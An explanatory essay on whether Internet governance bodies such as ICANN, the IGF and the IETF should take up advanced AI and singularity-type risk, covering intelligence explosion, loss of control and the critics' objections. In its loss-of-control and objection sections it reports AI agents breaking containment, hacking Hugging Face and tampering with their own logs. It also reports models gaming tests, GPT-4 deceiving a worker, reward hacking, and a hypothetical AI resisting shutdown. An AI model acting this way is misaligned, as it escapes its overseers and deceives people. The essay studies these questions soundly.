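# Should Internet Governance Bodies Address Advanced AI and Singularity-Type Risks?

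## Background: the Internet's governing bodies and the risks in question

Internet governance means making and applying the shared rules, standards and programmes by which the Internet works and grows. Several organisations share this work. A non-profit corporation in California coordinates domain names, engineers in open working groups write the protocols that computers use to exchange data, a UN agency deals with telecommunications between states, and a yearly UN forum hosts discussion among everyone with a stake. These bodies developed around a communications network, but artificial intelligence (AI) has moved onto their agendas since the mid-2010s. Some people now want them to address its most extreme possible outcome, AI that people can no longer steer or stop, while others want them to keep to the network. Part of the disagreement is over what the term "Internet governance" covers,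 which governments have argued about once before.

### What Internet governance covers

The term "Internet governance" had no agreed meaning in December 2003, when heads of state met in Geneva for the first half of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS). They disagreed over whether the existing institutions suited a global network, and they asked the UN Secretary-General to convene a group whose tasks included defining the term. The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) had 40 members from governments, business and civil society, who served in a personal capacity. In November 2005, governments adopted its definition almost unchanged as paragraph 34 of the WSIS *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005).

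Under that paragraph, Internet governance is the development and application of "shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures, and programmes" that shape the Internet's "evolution and use". Governments, the private sector and civil society all take part, "in their respective roles". In the next paragraph, governments reserved policy authority over Internet-related public issues to states, while recognising the roles of companies in technical and economic development and of civil society, especially at community level. A multistakeholder process can therefore include all these groups and still leave states with a claim to final authority over policy.

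The phrase "evolution and use" can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, Internet governance covers only the coordination of names, addresses and protocols. A domain name has to lead to the same place from anywhere in the world, so somebody must coordinate who holds it, and computers must follow common protocols to exchange data. The broad reading emphasizes "use" and includes whatever shapes what people do online. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a professor of Internet policy who sat in the working group, recalls in CircleID's *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN* that its members discussed both versions at length before choosing the broad one, which includes cybersecurity, the digital economy and human rights. Governments at the World Summit on the Information Society then also adopted the broad reading. Paragraph 58 of the Agenda extends Internet governance beyond naming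 and addressing to security, development and "issues pertaining to the use of the Internet".

The Agenda's text therefore adopts the broad reading. The narrow reading remains mainly as a view about what particular organisations ought to do, and the Agenda is compatible with that view because defining a field gives no one any powers. Governments added in paragraph 79 that diverse matters of Internet governance would stay with other forums. A topic can fall within Internet governance and still lie outside every Internet body's mandate, meaning the tasks and limits that its founding text or members have set.

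The Working Group on Internet Governance also sorted its subject matter into four categories. The first was infrastructure and critical resources, for which existing organisations were already responsible. The second was spam, network security and cybercrime, which belonged directly to Internet governance, though the group thought the kind of global cooperation they needed was "not well defined". The third was intellectual property and international trade, which affected the Internet but reached far beyond it and were the responsibility of other institutions. The fourth was development, especially building skills in poorer countries. Advanced AI does not fit neatly into any of these categories. An AI system that breaks into computers over the network resembles a cybercrime problem. A system that surpasses the people who built it is more like trade, because the issue is much larger than the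 Internet, but in 2005 no institution was responsible for it.

Kleinwächter reports that the UN General Assembly restated the definition in December 2025, at the end of its 20-year review of the summit (WSIS+20). IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, reports that the Assembly adopted the text by consensus on 17 December, although Kleinwächter says more than a dozen states voiced dissatisfaction with it. AI governance has no equivalent definition. In DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), a review for the registry of Germany's .de domain, Kleinwächter observes that many people take "AI governance" to mean regulation and that they disagree even about that.

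### Five bodies and their powers

Five bodies come up often in the debate. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) grew out of the Tunis Agenda and became permanent in December 2025. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates domain names and other unique identifiers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the Internet's core technical standards, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) does the same for the Web, the pages and applications that run on top of the Internet. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for telecommunications.

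| Body | Who decides | What it can decide | Does the result bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGF | Nobody, in the formal sense; an advisory group plans the programme, and governments, companies, civil society and technical experts take part | What to discuss; it may also flag emerging issues and, "where appropriate", make recommendations | No |
| ICANN | Its board, largely on policies that its community of companies, users and technical groups works out; governments advise | Policy for domain names, and the coordination of other unique identifiers | Yes, through contracts with the companies that run and sell domain names |
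| IETF | Individual participants, by "rough consensus" | Technical standards for Internet protocols | No; companies adopt the standards by choice |
| W3C | Mainly its member organisations, by consensus | Technical standards for the Web | No; adoption is again by choice |
| ITU | Member states; companies join in technical work | Treaties on telecommunications and radio, resolutions that direct the agency's work, technical recommendations | Treaties bind the states that accept them; recommendations are voluntary unless a state writes them into law |

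Only ICANN and the ITU can bind anyone, and each only within its own field. None of the five bodies can order an AI company to test a model or stop training one. The voluntary standards have more force than the last column suggests, because a product that doesn't follow them may be unable to connect with other products.

### Intelligence explosion and singularity

Singularity-type risk is the risk from AI that improves so fast, or becomes so capable, that people can no longer steer or stop it. The concern about speed goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, dated 1965 by some writers). Good called a machine ultraintelligent if it could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines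 than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, which counts against his timing but doesn't affect his argument for an intelligence explosion.

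The claim that self-improvement would repeat needs defending, because a machine might improve on its own design once and then find each further improvement harder than the last. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) restate the argument with this difficulty in mind in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group includes academics and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that are trying to automate their own research. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. AI systems take over research tasks, which effectively enlarges the research staff. The larger staff then builds better AI systems, which enlarge the staff again. New software can be used in this loop almost at once, whereas new chips have to be manufactured first.

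Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on what they call the returns to research effort, *r*. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty of the work outweighs the added labour, and progress fades. If *r* equals 1, the two balance and progress continues at the same pace. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates Chan and colleagues cite, put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Those estimates rest on thin data, and *r* accounts for only one obstacle, the growing difficulty of the work. Computing power or data may also run short, some tasks may resist automation, and some work takes time, such as training runs that last three months or more. Critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet, whose position appears in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026),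 argue that such constraints prevent runaway acceleration.

The word "singularity" in its present sense comes mainly from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took the word from a remark by John von Neumann about accelerating technological change in general, and tied it to one cause, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. At that point, Vinge wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The intelligence explosion is therefore a process, while the singularity is the point beyond which people can no longer forecast, because something more intelligent than they are is driving events.

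Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to emerge between 2005 and 2030, either from AI programs or by other routes. He thought that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence, and that the worldwide Internet might do so before any other route succeeded. If he had been right about the Internet, its governing bodies would have had an obvious claim to the subject. Chan and colleagues instead see the danger in AI systems that do research inside the companies that make them, where much of the change could happen before outsiders see it. Vinge also doubted that law could do much. He argued that every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a ban would merely ensure that somebody else made the advance first, though he allowed that people could still influence the starting conditions.

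Two related terms refer only to levels of ability, not to speed. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, close to what Good called ultraintelligence. Vinge distinguished a weak form, a humanlike mind that runs much faster, from a strong form that thinks in ways no increase in speed could produce. He suggested that a dog's mind might run for a thousand years without reaching one human insight. Some governments now use "super intelligence" more loosely, so its meaning can differ between diplomatic texts and research papers.

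### Loss of control

People could lose control of AI without an intelligence explosion. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, describe loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both AI systems actively undermining the measures that restrain them and people passively ceding control. Passively ceding control could take years and involve no sudden jump in AI ability.

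Other definitions of loss of control are broader. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and does not require the loss to be lasting. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds no common, clear definition in either the AI literature or other safety-critical industries, even though California already requires leading AI developers to report loss-of-control incidents.

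An incident described by Chan and colleagues shows why the wording matters. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 AI agents, systems that act over many steps with tools, to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Agents in the group coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained Internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity. One could argue that OpenAI temporarily lost control of them under the European wording, but not under that of Bengio and colleagues unless nobody had a way to regain control. Chan and colleagues treat the episode as a breach of containment and reserve "loss of control" for more capable systems that might persist outside their operators' infrastructure.

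An explosion could also be dangerous without any loss of control. A state that kept full command of its AI might use an explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Researchers disagree about how near these risks are. Bengio and colleagues, on evidence up to December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the abilities that loss of control would require. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates loss-of-control scenarios as weakly plausible. Chan and colleagues think the threshold for an explosion is probably getting closer.

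Present harms from AI differ from singularity-type risks because somebody can still withdraw the system, retrain it or prosecute the user, at least in principle. The difficulty is getting them to do it. Singularity-type risk concerns situations in which those options no longer exist. Present harms include criminals' use of AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images. Propagandists can also use it to produce disinformation, and a biased system may treat some groups of people worse than others. Bengio and colleagues call the criminal uses well documented, though systematic figures on how common they are remain scarce. Some incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in, are relevant to both categories because they do damage now and also suggest that worse could follow. Experts still divide their work this way. Bengio and colleagues left bias, privacy and copyright out of their 2026 edition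 to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly because a new UN scientific panel would look at the broader concerns.

### Four questions in one

The first question is whether Internet governance bodies should address advanced AI at all, or leave it to national governments and the institutions that states have built for AI. If they should address it, they need a basis for doing so. A body's founding text might already cover the subject, its members might add it, or the body might claim it because AI agents now act across the network it looks after. Taking up matters that a founding text does not clearly cover is mandate stretching, which some may see as sensible adaptation and others as overreach.

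People can also disagree about the forum, since an open discussion, a technical standard, a contract and a treaty do very different things, and about scope, which could run from the conduct of AI agents online to AI in general, or as far as a superintelligence that nobody has yet built. They can combine their answers in almost any way. An engineer might want the IETF to write a standard by which AI agents identify themselves, but object to holding even one session there on superintelligence. A diplomat might think superintelligence is a good subject for the IGF because the IGF cannot decide anything about it.

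## The proposal to build AI governance on Internet governance

In the DENIC review, Wolfgang Kleinwächter, who helped write the 2005 definition of Internet governance, sorts people who compare it with AI governance into two camps. The first, mainly from the Internet community, argues that AI could not exist without the Internet, and that principles such as openness, accountability and bottom-up policymaking therefore apply to AI too, with some further development. The second, mainly from business, computer science and mathematics, thinks AI is new enough to need new principles. Its members argue that domain names and IP addresses need a coordinator, whereas AI's critical resources are data and algorithms, which do not lend themselves to global coordination. Kleinwächter adds that the community around companies such as Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI has little connection to the people who built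 the Internet or to their ideas.

Kleinwächter himself belongs to the first camp, with reservations. In a statement to the UN in April 2026, which he published on CircleID, he argued that three elements of the 2005 definition suit AI: all groups take part, they share principles and rules, and they consider technical and political questions together. But he also said that AI acts much more autonomously than the Internet's technical systems and carries higher risks, including the risk that AI systems will produce others that escape human control. He wants such risks to be "a central part of any AI governance" and thinks they call for regulation, whereas the technical community could run the Internet from day to day without much danger. He therefore thinks the Internet's example is least sufficient for singularity-type risks.

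Some supporters of the proposal want existing Internet bodies to take up AI, and others want new AI bodies to copy the way Internet bodies work. The difference matters because a good reason to copy ICANN does not show that ICANN itself should take up AI.

### Dependence on the Internet

AI companies train models on text from the Web, most people reach those models online, and AI agents act across the network. Governments agreed in Tunis that Internet governance includes the use of the Internet, and under that definition much of AI seems to fall within it. Vint Cerf, who co-designed the Internet's basic protocols and works for Google, took this view in March 2026 on a mailing list where Crépin-Leblond (2026) had opened a discussion of the subject. Cerf wrote that the Internet "writ large" covers the whole "digital waterfront, including AI".

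AI depends only partly on the Internet, however. At the IGF's 2024 Riyadh session *DC-CIV & DC-NN From Internet Openness to AI Openness*, Anita Gurumurthy of IT for Change credited Cerf himself with the point that people use the Internet to reach AI applications but the systems don't need it to operate. The argument would also apply to banks and hospitals, which depend on the Internet, yet few people conclude that Internet bodies should set rules for lending or surgery.

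A narrower claim about the places where AI and the Internet meet still holds. AI is already causing harm in one of them, which Sandrine Elmi Hersi, who works on Internet openness at the French telecoms regulator, described in Riyadh. Chatbots often give one answer with no clear sources instead of the links a search engine offers, so users have less control over what they read and publishers may lose their reason to produce content.

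Under the narrower claim, Internet bodies also have some role in addressing long-run risk. An AI system that escaped its operators would probably need the network to copy itself or gather resources, much as OpenAI's agents needed it to reach Hugging Face. Maarten Botterman, a former chair of ICANN's board, suggested on the mailing list that the Internet could support accountability for AI by guaranteeing that addresses and messages are genuine. This might help people trace a runaway system, but it would not stop a company from building one in its own data centre.

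### Experience of coordination across borders

Supporters also argue that AI's effects cross borders and that Internet bodies have decades of experience with cross-border problems. Roxana Radu, a researcher on Internet governance, made this case in June 2025 at an IGF workshop in Norway, *WS 187 Bridging Internet and AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025). She said that AI governance has produced plenty of ethical principles, while people in Internet governance have spent 30 years building theirs into everyday practice. As an example, she said that after long experience of misuse, the Internet field came to emphasise collecting no more personal data than a service needs, whereas AI developers collect data in case a machine later finds a use for it.

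Radu's example concerns a present harm. Whether experience with Internet governance would help with long-run risk depends on why coordination worked for the Internet. William Drake, who took part in the debates of 20 years ago, gave the workshop a partial answer. He said states agreed on telecommunications rules because, without them, radio signals would interfere and networks would fail to connect. Drake called this a "functional demand" for governance and said it was unclear which parts of AI absolutely require something similar.

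Internet protocols and agreements to slow AI development create very different incentives. A company usually gains by following the Internet's common protocols, even without enforcement, whereas one that agrees to develop AI more slowly may lose ground to a rival that breaks the agreement. Both companies would suffer if AI escaped human control, so they share an interest in caution, but each would prefer that the other slow down. Internet bodies have much more experience with the first kind of agreement, which participants keep because leaving would hurt them.

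Alejandro Pisanty, a Mexican academic and veteran of ICANN, asked the workshop why OpenAI, Google or Meta would accept limits and help pay for an institution to administer them. He said domain-name companies agreed to negotiate partly because they feared the US government would impose strong competition rules. On the mailing list he later compared AI with the tobacco industry, where powerful companies denied the problem, then denied responsibility for it, and accepted mild regulation only to avoid something harsher.

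Unlike AI, the Internet also began under government direction. Kim (2026) notes in *Nobody's Blueprint* that for its first two decades US agencies set the research agenda and defined the protocols, while private firms worked within that public framework. The Internet's experience may still be useful for AI, but its methods would probably need the backing of a government that companies believed was ready to act.

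### The people whom AI summits leave out

If AI escaped human control, it would affect people who had never used it, and there is a strong case for giving people a say over risks that others impose on them. The main AI summits bring together governments and large companies. Global Partners Digital reports in *The AI Governance Void* (2026) that it and many other civil society groups left the February 2026 summit in India uneasy about how close the host seemed to the AI industry. Internet bodies, by contrast, usually let individuals and small organisations speak. Kleinwächter thinks AI governance needs equally broad participation, because rules dictated by any single group could lead to "subordination, exploitation and political tyranny".

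This argument applies to long-run risk at least as well as to present harms. Its weak point is that it assumes attendance leads to influence. Andrew Campling, who works on Internet standards, told the 2025 IGF workshop that the dominant AI companies have no commercial reason to join a collaborative process. He said they could easily game it, and that by the time everyone agreed, the result would be irrelevant. He would draw on the experience of social media to impose a duty of care on companies, along with a precautionary principle.

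Internet governance bodies include few specialists in advanced AI. According to Kleinwächter, the 40-member advisory group that plans the IGF has almost no overlap in expertise with the UN's 40-member AI panel, whose only Internet specialist is its co-chair, Maria Ressa. An IGF discussion of runaway AI could therefore include many of the people at risk but lack experts on how the systems behave.

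### Early discussion

Of the supporters' arguments, only the one from timing is mainly about long-run risk. Discussion in a forum that cannot bind anyone has little downside, and if AI does slip out of human control, discussion afterwards may be useless. Even someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely might therefore want to discuss it now. *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI* (2025), published on a futurist blog, puts the danger of waiting bluntly: "Once the singularity arrives, leverage is gone".

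Discussing superintelligence takes a forum's time away from issues such as affordable access and cybercrime. Milton Mueller, a scholar of Internet governance, goes further and objects that fears of general AI are a poor basis for governance at all. Early discussion can also fade without result. Drake remarked in 2025 that policymakers who used to discuss safety had moved on to innovation and investment. The argument for starting early doesn't favour Internet bodies in particular, because a scientific panel or a parliament could start just as early. It supports putting the subject on an agenda somewhere, but not adopting a technical standard, a contract or a treaty.

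Explicit calls for Internet bodies to discuss the singularity are hard to find. In 2017, Constance Bommelaer of the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open Internet, wrote on CircleID about its community's concerns over AI, including the loss of human agency and decision-making, and technology changing faster than policy. She did not mention the singularity, and most of her article was about jobs and AI's benefits. The IGF's *Making Artificial Intelligence (AI) Work for Equity and Social Justice* (2017) put AI on the forum's programme as a question of fairness. Kleinwächter's statement of April 2026 addresses uncontrolled AI much more directly, but he wrote it for the UN's new Global Dialogue. His only proposal for the IGF was that its advisory group and the UN AI panel exchange liaisons.

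A reader therefore has to assemble most of the case for taking singularity-type risk to Internet bodies from arguments about AI in general. The dependence and experience arguments are much weaker when applied to this risk. The inclusion and timing arguments weaken less, but they favour discussion over rule-making.

### The 2026 exchange over ICANN as a model

The most prominent supporter of copying an Internet body is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In a July 2024 newspaper article, he pointed to ICANN as an example for institutions that would set norms for AI (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’*). People with long experience of ICANN argued over the comparison in early 2026 and were much less enthusiastic.

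Chris McElroy, a search-marketing consultant who had taken part in several Internet governance working groups, began the exchange in February with a list of 21 questions, published on CircleID as *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*. Many of the questions express doubts. He asked whether AI bodies would drift beyond their mandates, as he thinks ICANN did when it became a proxy for disputes over content and politics, and whether engineers' practice of reaching rough consensus and testing working code makes sense for AI, where the code may harm people immediately. In the only question that mentions catastrophe, he asked why rough consensus would solve AI bias or "existential risk" if it had failed to solve domain name abuse. He grouped the two together, although people would have a chance to correct a biased system but not one that had caused an existential catastrophe.

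ICANN manages the root, the single list where every domain name look-up starts, and anyone who wants a working entry has to accept ICANN's terms. AI has no root, and Mark Datysgeld, who replied beneath the article, thought this made the two cases entirely different. Anyone can copy the weights of a released model, the numbers it learned in training, then retrain the model and run it on a consumer graphics card. He wrote that governments can still put pressure on the supply of computing power and on the main distribution platforms, but they cannot remove abilities that already exist on hard drives around the world.

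Datysgeld's argument is strong for released models and the harms people now do with them. It is weaker for the systems that might set off an intelligence explosion, because developing frontier AI takes far more computing power than a home computer has. There may be a point of control over those systems, but it lies with chip suppliers, data-centre owners and governments rather than any Internet body.

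Charles Mok, a research scholar at Stanford and a trustee of the Internet Society, answered McElroy in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*. He argued that ICANN arose in unusually favourable circumstances. The US government wanted to hand over administration of key Internet resources, and the Internet's pioneers had spent years debating how to run them. Domain names also had to be unique, which allowed companies to charge for them and gave ICANN a steady income. Above all, people wanted "one world, one Internet". Mok doubted that any sane person wants "one world, one AI". Most users and governments want competing systems, and many countries see having their own AI as a way to protect their autonomy and language.

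Mok used "singularity" in this passage to mean a single AI for everyone, not AI that runs out of control. His argument is a good reason to doubt that AI needs a central coordinator like ICANN. It is much less relevant to catastrophic risk, because countries with separate AI systems can still face a common danger. If ten countries each built an AI that might escape control, each would have reason to care how the others had built theirs. Their problem would be closer to preventing epidemics than to allocating domain names, and it would call for common safety rules and some way to check that countries followed them.

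Sophia Bekele disagreed with Mok on 6 March in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*. Bekele, who heads DotConnectAfrica, a former applicant to run the .africa domain, took Mok to be offering ICANN as a model. Her evidence came from ICANN's Independent Review Process, in which outside panels decide whether ICANN has broken its own rules. DotConnectAfrica won its review, but a US legal doctrine then kept its further evidence from reaching trial because its lawyers had earlier argued that the review was its only forum. Another applicant won its review and was awarded $235,000 in fees, yet ICANN still denied its applications for .inc, .llc and .llp. A dispute over .persiangulf lasted 11 years and ended without a ruling in January 2026, when it emerged that the claimant company had been dissolved in 2018.

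Bekele was a party to one of these disputes and chose the others to support her case, so they don't establish how well the process works overall. They do show that people can win a review and still receive no remedy. For AI, the delay may matter more than the lack of a remedy. An 11-year dispute over a domain ending is a serious failure for those involved, but a review that slow could not restrain AI that was improving from month to month.

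Mok replied the next day that he had never held ICANN up as a model and that his answer to McElroy's question had been "no". He accepted that civil society's role in ICANN is imperfect, and said that on cynical days he might even call it decorative. But he wrote that ICANN had included civil society from the beginning, while AI governance had not. The lesson he drew from the Internet was about sharing power and didn't depend on ICANN's structure.

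Bekele wrote on 12 March that she had read Mok in good faith. She quoted a LinkedIn post from July 2024 in which she said Mok had called ICANN a "potential model" for AI governance. The quoted passage matches Altman's article of that month word for word, so Mok may only have been sharing the article. By the end of the exchange, neither was defending ICANN as a template. Both wanted AI governance to give more power to people outside governments and large companies, but neither had explained how to make the strongest AI developers accept that.

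### Carrying Internet principles over to AI

The IGF sessions of 2024 and 2025 approached the question through principles instead of institutions. Two of the forum's volunteer groups organised them. One works on core Internet values and the other on network neutrality, the rule that Internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Cerf warned the 2024 session against forcing AI to have the qualities that make the Internet useful. Luca Belli, one of the organisers, repeated Cerf's description of the Internet and AI as "two different beasts" when he opened the June 2025 workshop.

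At the 2025 workshop, Renata Mielli, who coordinates Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, considered whether each of the committee's ten Internet principles suited AI. She thought that several did, including human rights, democratic governance, diversity and common standards. She thought network neutrality did not, because it concerns telecommunications infrastructure and AI is not neutral. In her view, the list also lacked some principles that AI needs. It had no separate principle that people should be able to explain a system's decisions, because the Internet's open protocols had never required one.

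Gurumurthy had given the further reason in 2024 that a neutral network ignores differences in the data it carries, whereas correcting a biased AI system may require developers to treat groups differently on purpose. Hersi still thought regulators could use the idea behind neutrality to stop the largest AI companies from shutting competitors out of data and computing power, or from directing users only to sources that already dominate.

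No speaker at either session discussed AI escaping human control. Pisanty came closest to dismissing the subject when he asked for institutions suited to risks "present in reality and not only the imaginary ones". *Follow-up to: WS#187 Bridging Internet & AI Governance* (2025) reports calls for regulation in high-impact areas such as healthcare and finance, and for global standards on AI safety and liability. Some of those standards might help with long-run risk, but the participants were thinking mainly of present uses. Openness and interoperability, the principles raised most often, have very different consequences when applied to more dangerous systems.

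#### Openness and the weights of a dangerous model

On the Internet, openness means roughly that anyone may connect, publish and build new services without asking permission. Kleinwächter includes open-source software and open data among the elements AI governance should adopt. Publishing the weights of a fairly harmless model lets researchers examine it and small companies build on it, and means fewer people depend on a handful of suppliers.

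Hadia Elminiawi asked the 2025 workshop whether unrestricted access would be acceptable if the model could help someone build a weapon. She suggested that developers instead publish the safeguards and keep the model closed. Outsiders could then inspect the protections without obtaining the dangerous abilities. If the developers also published the weights, users could retrain the model to ignore its safeguards, and nobody could recall the copies. Yik Chan Chin, who works with the IGF's policy network on AI, had similar doubts in 2024 about innovation without permission, because AI is complex and behaves unpredictably.

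Closed weights also carry risks, because they leave the most capable systems with a few companies, where outsiders may not notice dangerous progress. Openness can mean several things, however, and Gurumurthy pointed out that developers call models "open" even when they reveal very little about them. A company could keep its weights secret and still disclose its safety tests, its incidents and the share of its research that AI now performs. For singularity-type risk, these disclosures are more useful than public access to the weights. The Internet's principle of openness therefore applies to advanced AI as a duty to inform, but not as a general right of access.

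#### Interoperability between agents and between rules

Interoperability, the ability of different systems to work together, transfers more easily. Cerf told the 2024 session that AI models were too different and too proprietary for much standardisation, "at least not yet". He made an exception for AI agents that communicate with one another, because human language is ambiguous and agents might misunderstand it as people do. In June 2025 he cited two standards under development, one for exchanges between agents and the Model Context Protocol, which he said gives AI systems a defined context to work in. He compared agents without such standards to children whispering a message down a line until it is garbled. Clear protocols could also help establish which agent, and so which company, was responsible when something went wrong.

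Easier communication between agents could be dangerous if the agents were working against their operators. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face improvised their own message board, so the absence of a common standard is a poor defence. A standard that required agents to identify themselves and keep records might make such coordination easier to detect, but only among agents that used it, and an AI system trying to evade control would have reason to avoid it.

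Radu observed that AI companies tend to set their own standards through the interfaces they offer to other developers, whereas a broader community can negotiate Internet standards that companies then choose to adopt. Drake did not expect American and Chinese firms to join an AI version of the IETF and "hum their support" for voluntary standards, as IETF engineers sometimes do to gauge agreement. These firms have some reason to cooperate when their agents have to work with other companies' services, but no comparable reason to agree on how fast to improve their models.

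Chin applied the same principle to rules. Europe, China and the United States classify AI risks differently, and she argued that their systems could be compatible without being identical. She suggested starting with risk assessment, liability for harm and training data. For long-run risk, compatible rules might mean that one country accepted another's safety tests, or that governments used the same threshold for a dangerous ability. The Internet is a useful precedent because its networks can be run very differently and still exchange data. But a network that breaks the common rules usually fails to connect, which everyone notices, while a government that ignored an AI safety threshold might gain an advantage before anyone found out.

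## The objection that fears of general AI are a poor basis for governance

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the fullest case from within Internet governance against building policy around runaway AI. He directs the Internet Governance Project, a research group that has taken part in digital governance debates for two decades. In 2024 he published two separate arguments. The first is that the idea of an all-powerful general AI rests on mistakes about intelligence, motives and power. The second is that "AI" is a loose name for many uses of computing, so nobody can govern it as a single thing. Both arguments would apply as much to a parliament or a new UN agency as to an Internet governance body.

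*The Myth of AGI* (Mueller, 2024) reviews writing from computer science, economics and philosophy to identify the assumptions behind the claim that AI could wipe out humanity. Mueller finds three and rejects them all: that a machine can have a "general intelligence", that it will form its own goals and try to preserve itself, and that superior calculation will give it unlimited power over physical resources and social institutions. The classic story of an AI takeover seems to need all three, since a machine would do nothing without goals and could do no harm without power. Mueller therefore has to refute only one of them to refute the story. His critics can answer that a weaker version of each assumption would be enough for a disaster, and most of the good replies take this form.

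### Whether a machine can be generally intelligent

Computer scientists disagree about whether AGI would match human intelligence or surpass it. According to a January 2026 Georgia Tech account of his later research, Mueller thinks both definitions depend on what "human intelligence" means. Computers already perform thousands of calculations in an instant, but that doesn't make them creative. If intelligence is a collection of different abilities, it makes little sense to imagine a machine that has more and more of it.

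Other sceptics doubt that current methods could produce general intelligence. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), the philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks general intelligence requires sentience, and she sees nothing in language models that could support experience. The computer scientists Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun argued in 2023 that a system trained only on language would never approximate human intelligence.

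Vallor, Browning and LeCun may be right about minds, but singularity-type risk depends less on general intelligence than it first appears. The self-improvement loop that Chan and colleagues describe needs AI that is good at AI research, whether or not it can feel pain or understand a joke. A company might build such a system before most philosophers would call it generally intelligent. But generality does affect how far the damage could spread. Brookings, which takes extinction risk more seriously than Mueller does, accepts that a narrow system does limited harm when it goes wrong. A system that could do only AI research would pose little direct danger to anyone outside the laboratory, but it might design a successor with much wider abilities.

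### Goals without human-like motives

Mueller argues that AI always works toward a goal that people have given it, through training or instructions. When a system seems to disobey, he blames inconsistencies in what people told it to do. In one of his examples, an AI that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game went round in circles instead, because that earned more points. He considers this a glitch in its reward system, not a sign of independence. He compares it to companies that obey the letter of a regulation while still doing harm, and says that computer scientists can reprogram a machine that does something wrong.

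The Brookings essay draws a different conclusion from the same boat race. It agrees with Mueller that AI models are tools and that their apparent independence is an illusion. But it treats the race as a small example of an unsolved problem, which is that developers can describe a task so that the system does what they asked for but not what they wanted.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper clip example shows how an AI could become dangerous without any change in its motives. Someone tells an extremely capable AI to make paper clips. It takes materials from every other activity to make more of them. When people try to switch it off, it resists, because it can't make paper clips once it is off. It has no fear of death and wants nothing for itself, but staying on would help it complete almost any long task. Even ordinary software can escape its author's control. A computer worm has no desires,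 yet the person who released it may be unable to stop it.

Regulators have not assumed human-like motives either. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* quotes the European Union's list of possible sources of loss of control, which includes deception, power-seeking behaviour, self-replication and self-improvement. A machine could do all of these things without being conscious. Mueller's charge that people project human feelings onto machines is therefore a good objection to stories in which a computer wakes up and rebels, but it does not address the problem of badly specified tasks.

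Mueller's stronger defence is that people can repair a faulty system. This is true if they notice the fault, can still reach the system and have time to act. Bengio and colleagues report growing experimental evidence that models can distinguish tests from real use. Some models also exploit flaws in their tests and learn to disguise their plans to do so. Developers who relied on those tests might miss faults that need repair. Mueller's comparison with regulated industries is also less reassuring than he seems to intend, because regulators can take years to close a loophole after companies find it.

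Both sides can cite the Hugging Face break-in. In *Import AI 471*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra's observation that the agents often helped their "peers" even when this didn't particularly benefit their task. That behavior fits poorly with the idea of a tool following instructions. Cahoon and Sparacino (2026), in *AI Governance*, report the opposite reading from David Hoffman, a professor who sees a failure of governance rather than "rogue AI", though he still wants outside oversight of how companies test their most advanced systems.

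### From intelligence to physical power

Mueller argues that an AI could not carry out its plans by calculation alone. It would need robots or some other physical means to act, as well as a power supply and the infrastructure to maintain itself. A data centre has none of this without people to run it. He adds that the laws of physics limit how large a machine can be and how much it can compute.

This is a serious objection to the idea that a machine could take over the world soon after becoming clever enough, but it is weaker if people do the physical work for the machine. Brookings describes a test in which researchers told GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, to hire a person to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep machines out. The model pretended to be someone with impaired vision, and the worker solved the puzzle. Companies and governments may also give AI power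 themselves by connecting it to payments, factories or weapons because it is useful there.

The laws of physics put some limit on an AI system's power, but that limit may be too high to be safe. Mueller also makes his opponents' assumption easier to reject by describing it as "unlimited" power. People could lose the practical ability to withdraw a system long before it controlled everything, for instance if hospitals and electricity grids could no longer work without it.

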